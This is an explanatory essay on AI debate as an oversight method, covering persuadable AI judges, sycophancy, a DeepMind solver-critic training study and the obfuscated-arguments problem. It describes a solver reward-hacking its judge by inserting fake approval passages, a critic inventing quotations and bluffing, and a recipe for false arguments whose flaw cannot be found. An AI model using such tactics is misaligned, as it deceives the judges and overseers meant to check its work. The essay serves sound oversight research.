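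### When following the better argument is a mistake

A high score is not necessarily a fault, because a judge that rules for the side with the better argument may be doing its job. Courts hear both sides because what they say may change the result, and a judge who had already decided would be useless to the parties. Suttle and Lillis want a judge to be open to persuasion but not too open, and they say the limit is a political question. Experienced judges disagreed about these cases, so either ruling may be defensible.

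But if each case does have one right answer, the scores limit how accurate the judge can be, and we can calculate that limit without knowing the right answers. Suppose the judge sides with the stronger advocate in some cases, whichever party that advocate represents, and always favours the same party in the rest. The stronger advocate wins every case that depends on the advocates and half of the others. If it wins 70% overall, 40% of the cases must depend on the advocates. Swapping the advocates would change the verdict in those cases, so on average half of those verdicts are wrong. The judge is therefore wrong at least 20% of the time, which equals p₂. For DeepSeek-chat in its most uneven pairing, the minimum error rate is about 40%.

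A low score does not make a judge accurate, since a judge that tossed a coin would also have a low score.

Even when both rulings are defensible, the parties may object to a result that depends on who wrote their brief. In *Judge Dread?*, an article for the Law Society of Ireland's Gazette, Suttle (2026) worries that a very persuadable AI judge would favour people who can pay for the best advocate, human or AI. The American Arbitration Association has launched a service in which AI takes the lead and a person reviews its output. Suttle adds that nobody knows whether human judges are more or less persuadable than these models, because finding out would mean experimenting on judges. The Philadelphia murder cases show that lawyers affect real verdicts, but much of that effect came from preparation and plea deals.

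### Judges that may not be able to tell the arguments apart

Larger models were mostly less persuadable than smaller ones from the same company. The main exception was the small model GPT-5-nano, which at its lowest reasoning setting had the lowest overall persuadability score of any judge. Suttle and Lillis suspected that it could not distinguish better arguments from worse ones, and the extended version adds tests that support this explanation.

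In one test, the researchers repeated the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. This changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. GPT-5-nano at its lowest setting had the 58% rate, compared with the 50% expected from choosing winners by coin toss. According to the figures in their table, seven of the 20 judges significantly favoured one position, and five of those favoured the second.

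Some verdicts would have changed without reordering the arguments, because models can answer the same question differently on different runs. With no arguments to read, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at its higher thinking setting gave its more common answer 97% of the time. At that rate, two runs would disagree in at most about 6% of trials, but reversing the order changed the verdict in 18%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced Gemini 3 Pro as a judge in this test, the same calculation gives up to 15% at the higher setting. Reversing the order changed 11% of its verdicts, so order may not have affected Gemini at all. A better control would have repeated the same arguments in the same order.

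Another test removed one of the advocates. The judges first decided a case from the facts alone, then read a GPT-5.1 argument against the answer they had given. The prompt left out the judge's earlier answer in one version of the test and included it in the other. The table gives the results for five of the judges.

| Judge | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Winner changed when order was reversed | Judge changed its answer after one opposing argument | Same, with its earlier answer in the prompt |
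|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 61% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (higher thinking setting) | 60% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (reasoning) | 70% | 27% | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-5-nano (minimal reasoning) | 59% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5-nano accepted a single advocate's position 82% of the time. With two advocates, their relative strength hardly affected its answers, probably because both arguments persuaded it and their effects cancelled out. GPT-5.1's answers changed little in either setting, which suggests that it already had its own answer.

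Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much more likely to abandon its answer when the prompt reminded it of that answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. When two advocates argue opposite sides, there is no single user's opinion to agree with, which is a small point in favour of debate over consultancy.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that AI judges were steadier with two debaters than with one consultant when assessing claims about Covid and the climate. A single consultant could improve the verdict more, but could also do more damage. When GPT-4o was the judge, it did better with a stronger consultant than with a weaker one. The smaller Qwen-2.5-7B was equally influenced by both, so it too may have had trouble judging the quality of what it read.

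### Legal content or style

A better advocate may win by finding a better legal point or just by writing more convincingly. To separate these two effects, Suttle and Lillis had the advocates write some arguments from the facts alone and others after reading a summary of the arguments in the real appeal. If weaker advocates lose because they miss legal points, the summary should help them catch up. Fourteen of the 20 judges were less persuadable when the advocates had the summary, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

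Suttle and Lillis also had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself, with only one copy given the summary. The advocates were therefore equally skilled and differed only in access to information. For both models, the copy with the summary won more often before all four judges, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Suttle and Lillis calculate that the copy with the summary would come out ahead in all eight comparisons by chance only 0.4% of the time. This calculation assumes that the eight results are independent, but the four judges heard the same two advocates, and AI judges tend to agree with each other. Legal content probably matters, but its effect was small in most of these contests.

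The judges were also usually harder to persuade in Irish cases than in American ones. Suttle and Lillis assume that models know more American law, which would give a good advocate more material for arguments. With only five cases from each country, the difference could just as well come from the particular cases.

Some features of the arguments were associated with winning, but not for every judge. Gemini 3 Pro tended to rule for the side that made fewer points, and the Qwen models for the side that made more. Arguments based mainly on the wording of a law did better than those based on its purpose, perhaps because advocates turn to purpose when the wording is against them.

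If the AI judges were responding to good legal argument, lawyers should recognise it too. Suttle and Lillis showed two law graduates 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and asked which argument would be more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected from random answers. Both preferred GPT-5.1's arguments overall, as the AI judges did, but neither ranked GPT-4o last. AI judges may therefore be reacting to something that lawyers do not value, though two graduates who disagree this often are a weak standard for comparison.

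### Detective stories with a known culprit

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had human judges assess debates about four short detective stories, on questions with known answers. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. One debater accuses Fiona Duncan, the thief, whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet. The other accuses Colonel Barrow, an innocent guest in a baggy suit with large pockets.

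Both debaters could use the whole story, while the judges read only the debate. Each debater spoke three times, first to describe the events, then to accuse a suspect, and finally to answer the other side. Liu and colleagues made the task harder by choosing the innocent character whom readers of the original puzzle had most often suspected.

They wrote one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones for each of four stories, 68 debates in all. In each altered debate, one side used one of four persuasive styles in its accusation and rebuttal. One style aimed to make the speaker seem more expert, and another more thorough. The other two exploited people's tendency to stick to a first impression or to overlook faulty reasoning. The side accusing the real culprit used the style in half of the altered debates, and the other side used it in the rest.

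This separates the effect of style from the effect of being right. In an earlier design, from *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), one model explained the correct answer neutrally while another argued persuasively for a false one, so only the wrong side had the advantage.

Liu and colleagues analysed verdicts from 369 people, each of whom judged one debate and earned a bonus for picking the side that accused the culprit. The styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). When the first speaker had the style, 66.9% of judges chose the first speaker's side, and when the second speaker had it, 49.7% did. The reported effect is half the difference between these two percentages.

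In the ordinary debates, 70.8% of people chose the first speaker's side, slightly more than when the first speaker had the persuasive style. In this sample, then, the styles helped only the second speaker, but that may be chance because only 72 people judged an ordinary debate. The 8.6-point figure comes from a model that assumes a similar effect for both speakers.

The styles helped the right side as often as the wrong one, so they made no difference to overall accuracy. Judges were right just over 51% of the time in both the ordinary and the altered debates, little better than guessing. People with so little idea of the answer may be easier to sway than the far more accurate judges in Michael and colleagues' human debates.

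### How far to trust the 8.6 points

No single style had a statistically significant effect. The four estimates ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, all in the same direction, but only about 75 people saw each style. The largest was for the style meant to seem thorough, which also gave the speaker another reason and more facts from the story, so the advantage in that quarter of the altered debates did not come from style alone.

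Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for their effect on AI judges. Six models read each altered debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side with the style and none moved away. Otherwise they generated it again. A persuasive style not selected this way would probably have less effect on people. But an AI system trained to win debates would also keep whatever worked on its judge, which is a form of reward hacking. Liu and colleagues did not test whether training produces these styles.

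The opponent's speeches stayed the same whether or not the other side used a persuasive style, so the opponent never pointed out faulty reasoning or empty jargon. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a style when the opponent doesn't respond to it, which is a kind of unequal advocacy. A good opponent might remove some of that effect.

Only 30% of judges noticed the style for themselves, correctly identifying the side that had used it when asked after the verdict. These judges had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Noticing the style may have helped them resist it, or people may be more willing to find fault with the side they voted against. The judges who noticed were no better than the rest at picking the culprit. Nearly half of the people who judged an ordinary debate also reported noticing bias.

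People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Most of that gap comes from the necklace story, where 29 of the 34 people who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who didn't. In another story, about a missing football player, those who cited physical evidence did slightly worse. Telling judges to look for physical evidence would help only when that evidence points to the culprit.

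### Comparing the two designs

The two headline figures are on the same scale. The side with the persuasive style won 58.6% of the altered debates, so p₂ is 0.086 by Suttle and Lillis's formula. This is near the lowest of their overall scores and well below the scores for their most uneven pairings. But the advantage was also smaller, so the result does not show that people are harder to persuade than AI judges. In the detective debates, both sides worked from a fixed plan of facts and reasons, whereas GPT-5.1 could find legal points that GPT-4o had missed.

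Suttle and Lillis's design is better for measuring how much a judge depends on the quality of the advocates, since it includes everything that makes one model a better advocate than another. But it cannot show whether better advocates lead the judge towards the right answer or away from it. Liu and colleagues can tell when the judge was wrong and, for three of the four styles, can attribute the shift to presentation. But their result covers a narrower advantage and rests on only four stories.

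The small number of stories matters most for Liu and colleagues' finding about speaking order. People were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. That would be the opposite of the second-speaker advantage that led Carro and colleagues to have their debaters write simultaneously. But the accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and the stories differed in difficulty, so the two where the accuser spoke first may have been easier. Suttle and Lillis avoided this problem by reversing the order within the same case.

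## Training a solver and a critic against each other

The advocates in those two experiments never learned from the verdicts, whereas the original debate proposal trains debaters by rewarding the winner. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first study to find that such training made judges more accurate. It used questions about stories and told the debaters which answers to defend. Its case for debate depended on models getting better at refuting arguments as they get better at making them.

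Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) dropped the assigned sides in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The Google DeepMind team trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one AI model grades another's work. Developers may need it for tasks without an answer key, such as open-ended research, but it is prone to reward hacking, especially when the grader is weaker than the model being trained. The team chose mathematics because the problems have known answers.

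### The reward and the judge's reliability

One round of the game goes like this:

1. The solver reads a problem similar to those in a mathematics competition and writes a solution ending in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads everything and votes on whether the final answer is correct. It votes eight times independently.
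4. The solver's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

The solver and the critic were the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different instructions, and the model learned from both roles at once. Each player could reason privately before writing. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The solver started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

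For comparison, the team trained a solver without a critic, using only the judge's votes. They trained another on the true answers to see how much it could learn from a nearly perfect grader.

They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts and FN the right ones it rejects. The score is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses. Kenton and colleagues counted a fall in this score during training as reward hacking.

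The invented example below shows why the score is useful. Each judge reads 100 solutions, of which 70 are right.

| Judge | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | MCC | Solver's average reward | Extra reward for being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 63 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Fooled by the solver | 70 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Fooled by the critic | 7 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

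The score falls when either the solver or the critic is fooling the judge. The extra reward for being right also falls, because a solver that almost always wins or almost always loses has little to gain from better mathematics.

### Results with and without a critic

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to add passages written as if by the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such passages by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's visible reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

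In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on top of a secretary's pile during the day, one at a time and in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 is typed before lunch. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? The solver answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 was always the first one typed after lunch. But the secretary might already have typed letter 9, or the boss might bring it later in the afternoon, so the right answer is 704. The solver also wrote that "Bob can't find flaws", using the paper's name for the critic, although this game had no critic. The judge called the reasoning sound and accepted the answer.

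With a critic, the judge's reliability stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. Peak accuracy on problems outside the training set was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

The two-point gain is small. Kenton and colleagues care more that the accuracy lasted, because developers without an answer key can't tell when a model's accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

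The size of the gain is also uncertain. The team did three training runs without a critic, four with one, and one on the true answers. They calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledged that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

Slower training may explain some of the delay in reward hacking, because the debate runs used a quarter of the usual learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. It is unlikely to explain all of the delay. When the team pitted earlier and later versions of the solver and critic against each other, neither seemed to improve much after about 40% of the training, yet the solver's accuracy did not collapse after that point.

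Several simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, reward hacking came faster. Making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered accuracy and eventually worsened the hacking. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. By contrast, Gould and colleagues (2026) selected the best of many drafts instead of training a model, and found that improving the critic this way added little.

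### A critic that always objects

In one of the paper's sample debates, the critic found a real error. The problem asked for the minimum value of a product. The solver found a lower limit for one of the quantities involved, assumed the quantity could reach it, and answered about 15.86. The true minimum is about 15.97, so the error would have been easy to miss. The critic explained in a few sentences why the quantity could not reach that limit, and the judge checked the point and rejected the solution. In another debate, the critic invented an objection to a correct solution, and the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection. The researchers picked these debates, so the examples don't show how often either thing happened.

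The critic's default instructions called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. Instructions to give the strongest evidence against the solution produced the same behaviour. This is because the critic gets no reward for persuading the judge to accept a solution.

Training also overrode an instruction to give convincing wrong answers. The solver's accuracy started low but reached about the same peak as before. The team considers this a mild test because they had only told the model to mislead, and had not tried the training on a model that had learned to do so.

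Once the critic objects to everything, the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objected. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. If the critic attacks only the 30 wrong ones, an objection proves that there is an error. If it attacks all 100, an attacked solution still has a 70% chance of being right, and the judge has to rely on the critique's content.

### A weaker judge and a right of reply

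Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. The judge could probably no longer solve the problems itself, so it depended more on the players.

This judge was least reliable with the solver alone, better with a critic, and best when the solver could also reply to the critique. With the reply, the solver was nearly as accurate as it was under the normal judge with a critic. In preliminary tests, the reply had not helped the normal judge, because that judge already performed adequately without it.

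In front of the weaker judge, the critic invented quotations, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and used bold type and capital letters. Without a reply from the solver, the judge was easily swayed. The solver's replies were just as emphatic, but they seemed to bring the judge back to the mathematical details, perhaps because the solver could point out that it had never written the words the critic attributed to it. The follow-up questions in Fluet and Lanzi's model of cross-examination serve a similar purpose.

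The judge's own ability also seems to matter. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compared 12 pairings of a judge with a model in training. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start ended up less deeply fooled (a correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14). The gap in ability between judge and model was a weaker predictor, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations.

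### How the critic came to win almost everything

All of these results depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and soon won on almost every problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton with the same title as the paper, describes how the solver's accuracy collapsed in these runs. The two players were equal in ability because they were the same model, but the game still favoured the critic.

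Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute this partly to the critic going second, which lets it fit its attack to a finished solution. They partly want this, because they keep only the solver's first answer after training and would like the critic to be as demanding as possible. They compare the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who argues the case whatever the truth, and they accept that it may lie. Real lawyers may defend a client they believe is guilty, but they may not knowingly make false statements to the court.

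The transcripts did not match the comparison. The critic pointed out specific mistakes, but it also used capital letters and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. A solver learns very little if these tactics defeat it whether its solution is right or wrong.

Kenton and colleagues think the long critiques worked because the judge was biased towards longer text. Other tests of AI judges had mixed results. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found hardly any such bias in 21 judges, but warned that the result might not hold for other tasks. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave judges answers padded with filler. Several, including a Gemini Flash model, preferred the padded versions, while Claude slightly preferred the originals.

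Neither result shows how well a judge will cope with a critic that has learned over thousands of attempts what persuades it. A bias that is small on ordinary text may be much larger on text written to exploit it. A longer critique also has room for more accusations and emphasis, so the judge may have been responding to those as much as to the number of words.

### Word limits and their cost

The team tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques, and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. The solver's original solution had no limit, and both players could still reason privately at length. The limits restored the balance, and accuracy was similar at all three. At 150 words the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy remained stable.

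The 150-word limit may leave a critic without room to explain a good objection. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that the judge could then miss subtle flaws. The experiment does not measure this problem, because longer critiques led to a collapse that left no useful comparison. In competition mathematics, a critic can often identify the wrong step in a few sentences, but a mistake in a long research project might take pages to explain, in which case the limit would favor the solver.

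A critic that can recognise a mistake may still struggle to convince the judge of it. In a separate test, the team trained only the critic, using solutions from a fixed model and the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The two scores are not directly comparable. The team suspects that the judge's votes were too erratic to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade. The problem resembles that of the Massachusetts tenants who knew they could demand a jury and still lost their homes.

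Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and critic in a similar way. The solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious critiques. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies mainly to problem difficulty, because their own model still had much to learn in both roles, while Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its easier problems. They think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted that model's reasoning. Carro and colleagues, who discuss both studies, consider debate a promising way to train models but call preventing exploitation of the judge "an open challenge".

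### Limits on speech and the law of evidence

Courts also restrict what advocates can say. In 2020 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe suggested that AI debate could borrow from the law of evidence, because courts have had a long time to discover which arguments mislead people. American federal courts generally admit any relevant evidence, but a judge may exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury, causing unfair prejudice or wasting time substantially outweighs its value. Other rules restrict second-hand statements and the use of a person's bad character to show that they did something bad on a particular occasion. O'Keefe proposed training debaters not to make equivalent arguments, or having a mediator remove them before the judge reads the debate.

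One objection is that these rules developed to serve a legal system with aims besides truth, and that the people who wrote them may have been wrong about what misleads a jury. O'Keefe replied that the legal system mostly pursues its other aims through other rules, such as time limits on lawsuits. He accepted some exceptions, such as the rule protecting confidential conversations between lawyers and clients.

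The text of the rules gives some support to both sides. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, the ultimate purpose is to find the truth and reach a just result, but courts should also be fair and avoid unjustifiable expense and delay. Some rules deliberately keep useful evidence out. If a guest falls from a balcony and the owner then fits higher railings, the guest cannot use the new railings to prove that the owner was negligent. The main reason, according to the official note published by Justia, is to avoid discouraging people from making things safer. The guest may still mention the railings for another purpose, such as showing who was responsible for maintaining the building, according to a teaching document from Indiana University. Courts also exclude evidence from some unlawful searches, however reliable it is, as in *Mapp v. Ohio*.

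These rules are meant to encourage balcony owners and restrain police, who play no part in an AI debate, so designers have no reason to copy them. The rules against misleading evidence are better candidates, although a rule designed for human jurors may not suit an AI judge. For example, a debater that writes out the judge's approval in advance might fool an AI judge, but few jurors would be fooled by a lawyer who did this.

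The DeepMind experiment had something like a rule against second-hand evidence. The judge was instructed to reject any solution that relied on an advanced theorem without proving it, and was warned that the solver might cite results that did not exist. The judge cannot question the mathematician behind a cited theorem, just as a jury cannot question an absent witness. The judge was also told to "ignore persuasive language", but the critic's capital letters and bluffs still worked, at least on the weaker judge. Evidence law often keeps misleading material from jurors because telling them to ignore it may not be enough.

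To exclude misleading material, someone has to recognise it. In a jury trial, the judge can rule on disputed evidence before the jury hears it. In debate, a mediator would have to tell misleading critiques from sound ones, and a mediator that could do this reliably would probably be a better judge than the one it was protecting. A word limit avoids this problem because a computer can enforce it without understanding the argument, but that also means it cuts good critiques as readily as bad ones. A ban on invented quotations would be more selective and almost as easy to enforce, since software can check each quotation against the solution.

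## False arguments whose flaw the honest side cannot find

Software can catch an invented quotation, but not the one false statement in an argument where every statement looks plausible. Suppose a debater defends a wrong answer with an argument of 100 steps, all of which must be true for it to work. The honest debater knows that the answer is wrong, and therefore that at least one step is false, but has time to check only five. If exactly one step is false and it looks no different from the rest, the honest debater has a 5% chance of finding it.

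The two debaters may be equally able, and the one who built the argument may not know where the flaw is either. They are still unequal, because building the argument was easier than finding its flaw. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). They had been testing debate with human debaters and judges, using physics problems that were hard for the judges. They had found remedies for several other dishonest tactics, such as changing the meaning of an ambiguous word mid-debate, but none for this one. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

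### How to build one

Barnes and Christiano describe a way to defend a false claim F. The debater chooses a statement A that neither side can settle and that seems about 50% likely to be true, then asserts that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two assertions is false, but nobody knows which. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way, using a new unsettled statement. After seven rounds there are 128 assertions and exactly one is false, so an assertion picked at random is more than 99% likely to be true.

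Barnes has since acknowledged, in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), that the recipe may not work for every claim.

A simpler example uses a number that is the product of two very large primes. A fast test proves that the number is not prime. A dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no factors below some value X and none above X. One half of that argument must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which half without knowing where the factors are, and no published method finds them quickly on an ordinary computer. In the prime-counting debate described earlier, Bob could identify the false half by counting the primes in it.

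### Why it is not enough to say that a flaw exists

The honest debater can tell the judge that a false argument must contain a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument of 100 steps. Checking a few steps will rarely show the judge which argument is false, because every step in the sound one holds up and so does nearly every step in the false one.

Suppose that half of all such arguments are sound. A judge who always accepts the complaint rejects every argument and is right 50% of the time, while one who ignores it unless someone points to a false step is right 52.5% of the time. An argument that survives the checks is only 51% likely to be sound, by the earlier formula for silence with q = 0.05.

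Sometimes the honest debater can explain why an argument is suspicious. In the large-number example, a judge might see that the dishonest argument depends on something very hard to check. But in physics, the debater's suspicion may rest on an intuition built up from many similar problems, which the debater can't turn into steps a layperson could follow. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% sure of far more things than they could prove to a layperson in this way.

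The problem is less severe if a wrong conclusion would require many false steps. The table shows how often five random checks would find at least one false step.

| False steps out of 100 | Chance that five checks find one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 68% |
| 50 | 97% |

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough to check, or if it fails only when many of its steps are false. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

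### Doubly-efficient debate

One response is to make the debater write everything down. In the original theory, debaters had unlimited computing power, so the honest one might have needed an impossibly long search to win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols that limit the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The simplest one has three steps:

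1. Alice writes out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge.
2. Bob reads it and either accepts it or points to one step as a mistake.
3. The judge checks that step only. Bob wins if it is wrong, and Alice wins if it is right.

If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs at most about T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with T. In the 100-step example, the protocol works because it assumes that Bob can read all 100 steps instead of five. The protocol also stops the trick with the large number, because Alice can't just assert that there are no factors below X, and writing out a check of every possible factor would take far too long.

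People sometimes disagree about whether a step is right, so a second version uses probabilities. In the paper's example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. Alice estimates that 75% of people would agree that the flaw exists. If Bob challenges this estimate, human raters judge only whether the flaw exists, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

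In this version the honest side is guaranteed to win only 60% of the time, although repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that figure. The final answer also must not be too sensitive to small changes in people's judgements. The number of judgements needed can be enormous even if it does not grow with the length of the argument. Even when a small change in the judgements changes the final answer by no more than the same amount, the published formula requires about 20 million samples, because the judge has to detect errors of a fraction of a percentage point. The theorem shows how the number of judgements scales with the length of the argument, and it should not be used to estimate how many an experiment would need.

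The main practical limitation is the need for a written argument. For a large change to a program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of code works and answer every plausible criticism in advance. An AI system may also know something from patterns in its training data without having a reasonably short argument that a person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and they leave open what happens when those judgements are wrong.

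The judge's reading time is less of an obstacle. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), if Alice writes out a logical calculation with a million steps, the judge needs to read only about 23 bits (zeros or ones). About 20 give the location of the mistake Bob alleges, and the other three are enough to check it. But the paper's general result assumes all-powerful debaters, and a judge who reads so little depends completely on Bob to point to the right place.

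### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, wanted to avoid writing out the whole argument. Their protocol explores a single branch of it, as the original proposal did, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. In outline, it works like this:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each answer is to be right. Alice earns a small reward that is larger on average when Bob thinks Alice's answer is likely.
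2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims that support it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The scoring rule compares Bob's old probability for the claim with what the new ones imply. Alice gains points from Bob if they differ in the direction Alice predicted, and loses points if they differ in the other direction.
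5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 for it. The points at stake increase each round.
6. When Alice reaches a subclaim simple enough for a person to judge, the person's verdict settles the last round.

To see how this deals with the earlier example, suppose that Alice presents all 100 steps at once. Bob knows that exactly one is false but not which, so Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being true and the whole argument no chance. Alice now has to choose a step and say which way Bob is wrong about it. If Alice says that 99% is too low, the gain is 0.01 when the step is true and the loss is 0.99 when it is false. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so the average gain is

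0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Saying that 99% is too high also gains nothing on average. Bob has beaten a false argument without finding the mistake in it. In legal terms, the burden of proof has moved to Alice, who must show where Bob's doubts are misplaced.

According to the general theorem, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with only moderately more computing power can keep her average reward for wrong answers close to zero. The theorem also guarantees that an Alice who answers correctly can earn at least a known minimum reward against any Bob, if she knows the right answer to every subclaim that might come up and the argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims do not add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. When both conditions hold and training reaches the right equilibrium, Alice will answer nearly all questions correctly. The result concerns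 averages over many questions, so the judge may still pick the wrong winner in a particular debate.

### Sound arguments that the protocol rejects

The stability condition is that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. An argument with a low ρ is robust. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two-thirds of them did. A sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives ρ = 4. But a proof with 100 steps that all have to be right has ρ = 100.

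Alice can lose even with a sound proof of that kind. A dishonest Bob gives each of the 100 true steps a 99% chance of being true and says that exactly one is false. He is then off by only one percentage point on each step, but has given the conclusion no chance. An honest Bob would give the same probabilities against a false argument. If the scoring assumes a ρ much lower than 100, Alice cannot win back enough points from such small errors.

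The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are sound, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept as the safer mistake. They suggest having a computer check mathematical proofs and leaving uncertain evidence to the debate. A lawyer's case or a scientific conclusion may well be stable if it depends on several independent pieces of evidence. A judge would still need to know that the pieces were independent, because three witnesses, for example, may have heard the same rumour.

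The original version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the paper's current authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision contains the corrected proof.

Barnes praised the technical work before the correction, but did not think it solved the examples from 2020 or should much change anyone's view of the problem. The difficulty had always been to accept long sound arguments while rejecting long false ones. Irving agreed that experiments are needed to find out how often obfuscated arguments arise in practice. This also seems to me the right reading of the theorem, which removes the reward for obfuscation but leaves an honest debater with only a fragile argument no better off.

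Training could also be slow, because the number of debates needed before Alice gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ = 4 and about 10 billion if ρ = 100. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to find one, because the construction in the proof uses the true answers.

The protocol still needs debaters of similar ability. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, a reader asked what happens when Alice knows where a flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) suggests that it may be unrealistic to assume that two AI systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful. It shows that a judge can sometimes check a single system by testing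 a small sample of the human judgements that system relies on. One of the paper's methods works when the result would stay the same even if a small share of those judgements were wrong, so it depends on a kind of robustness, as prover-estimator debate does. The paper also cites a proof that no single-system method can work for every computation of this type.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, ran the first full training test of prover-estimator debate, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. Training did not produce truthful reasoning. The models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or became uninformative. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what models can learn in training, and argue that the models' small size only partly explains it.

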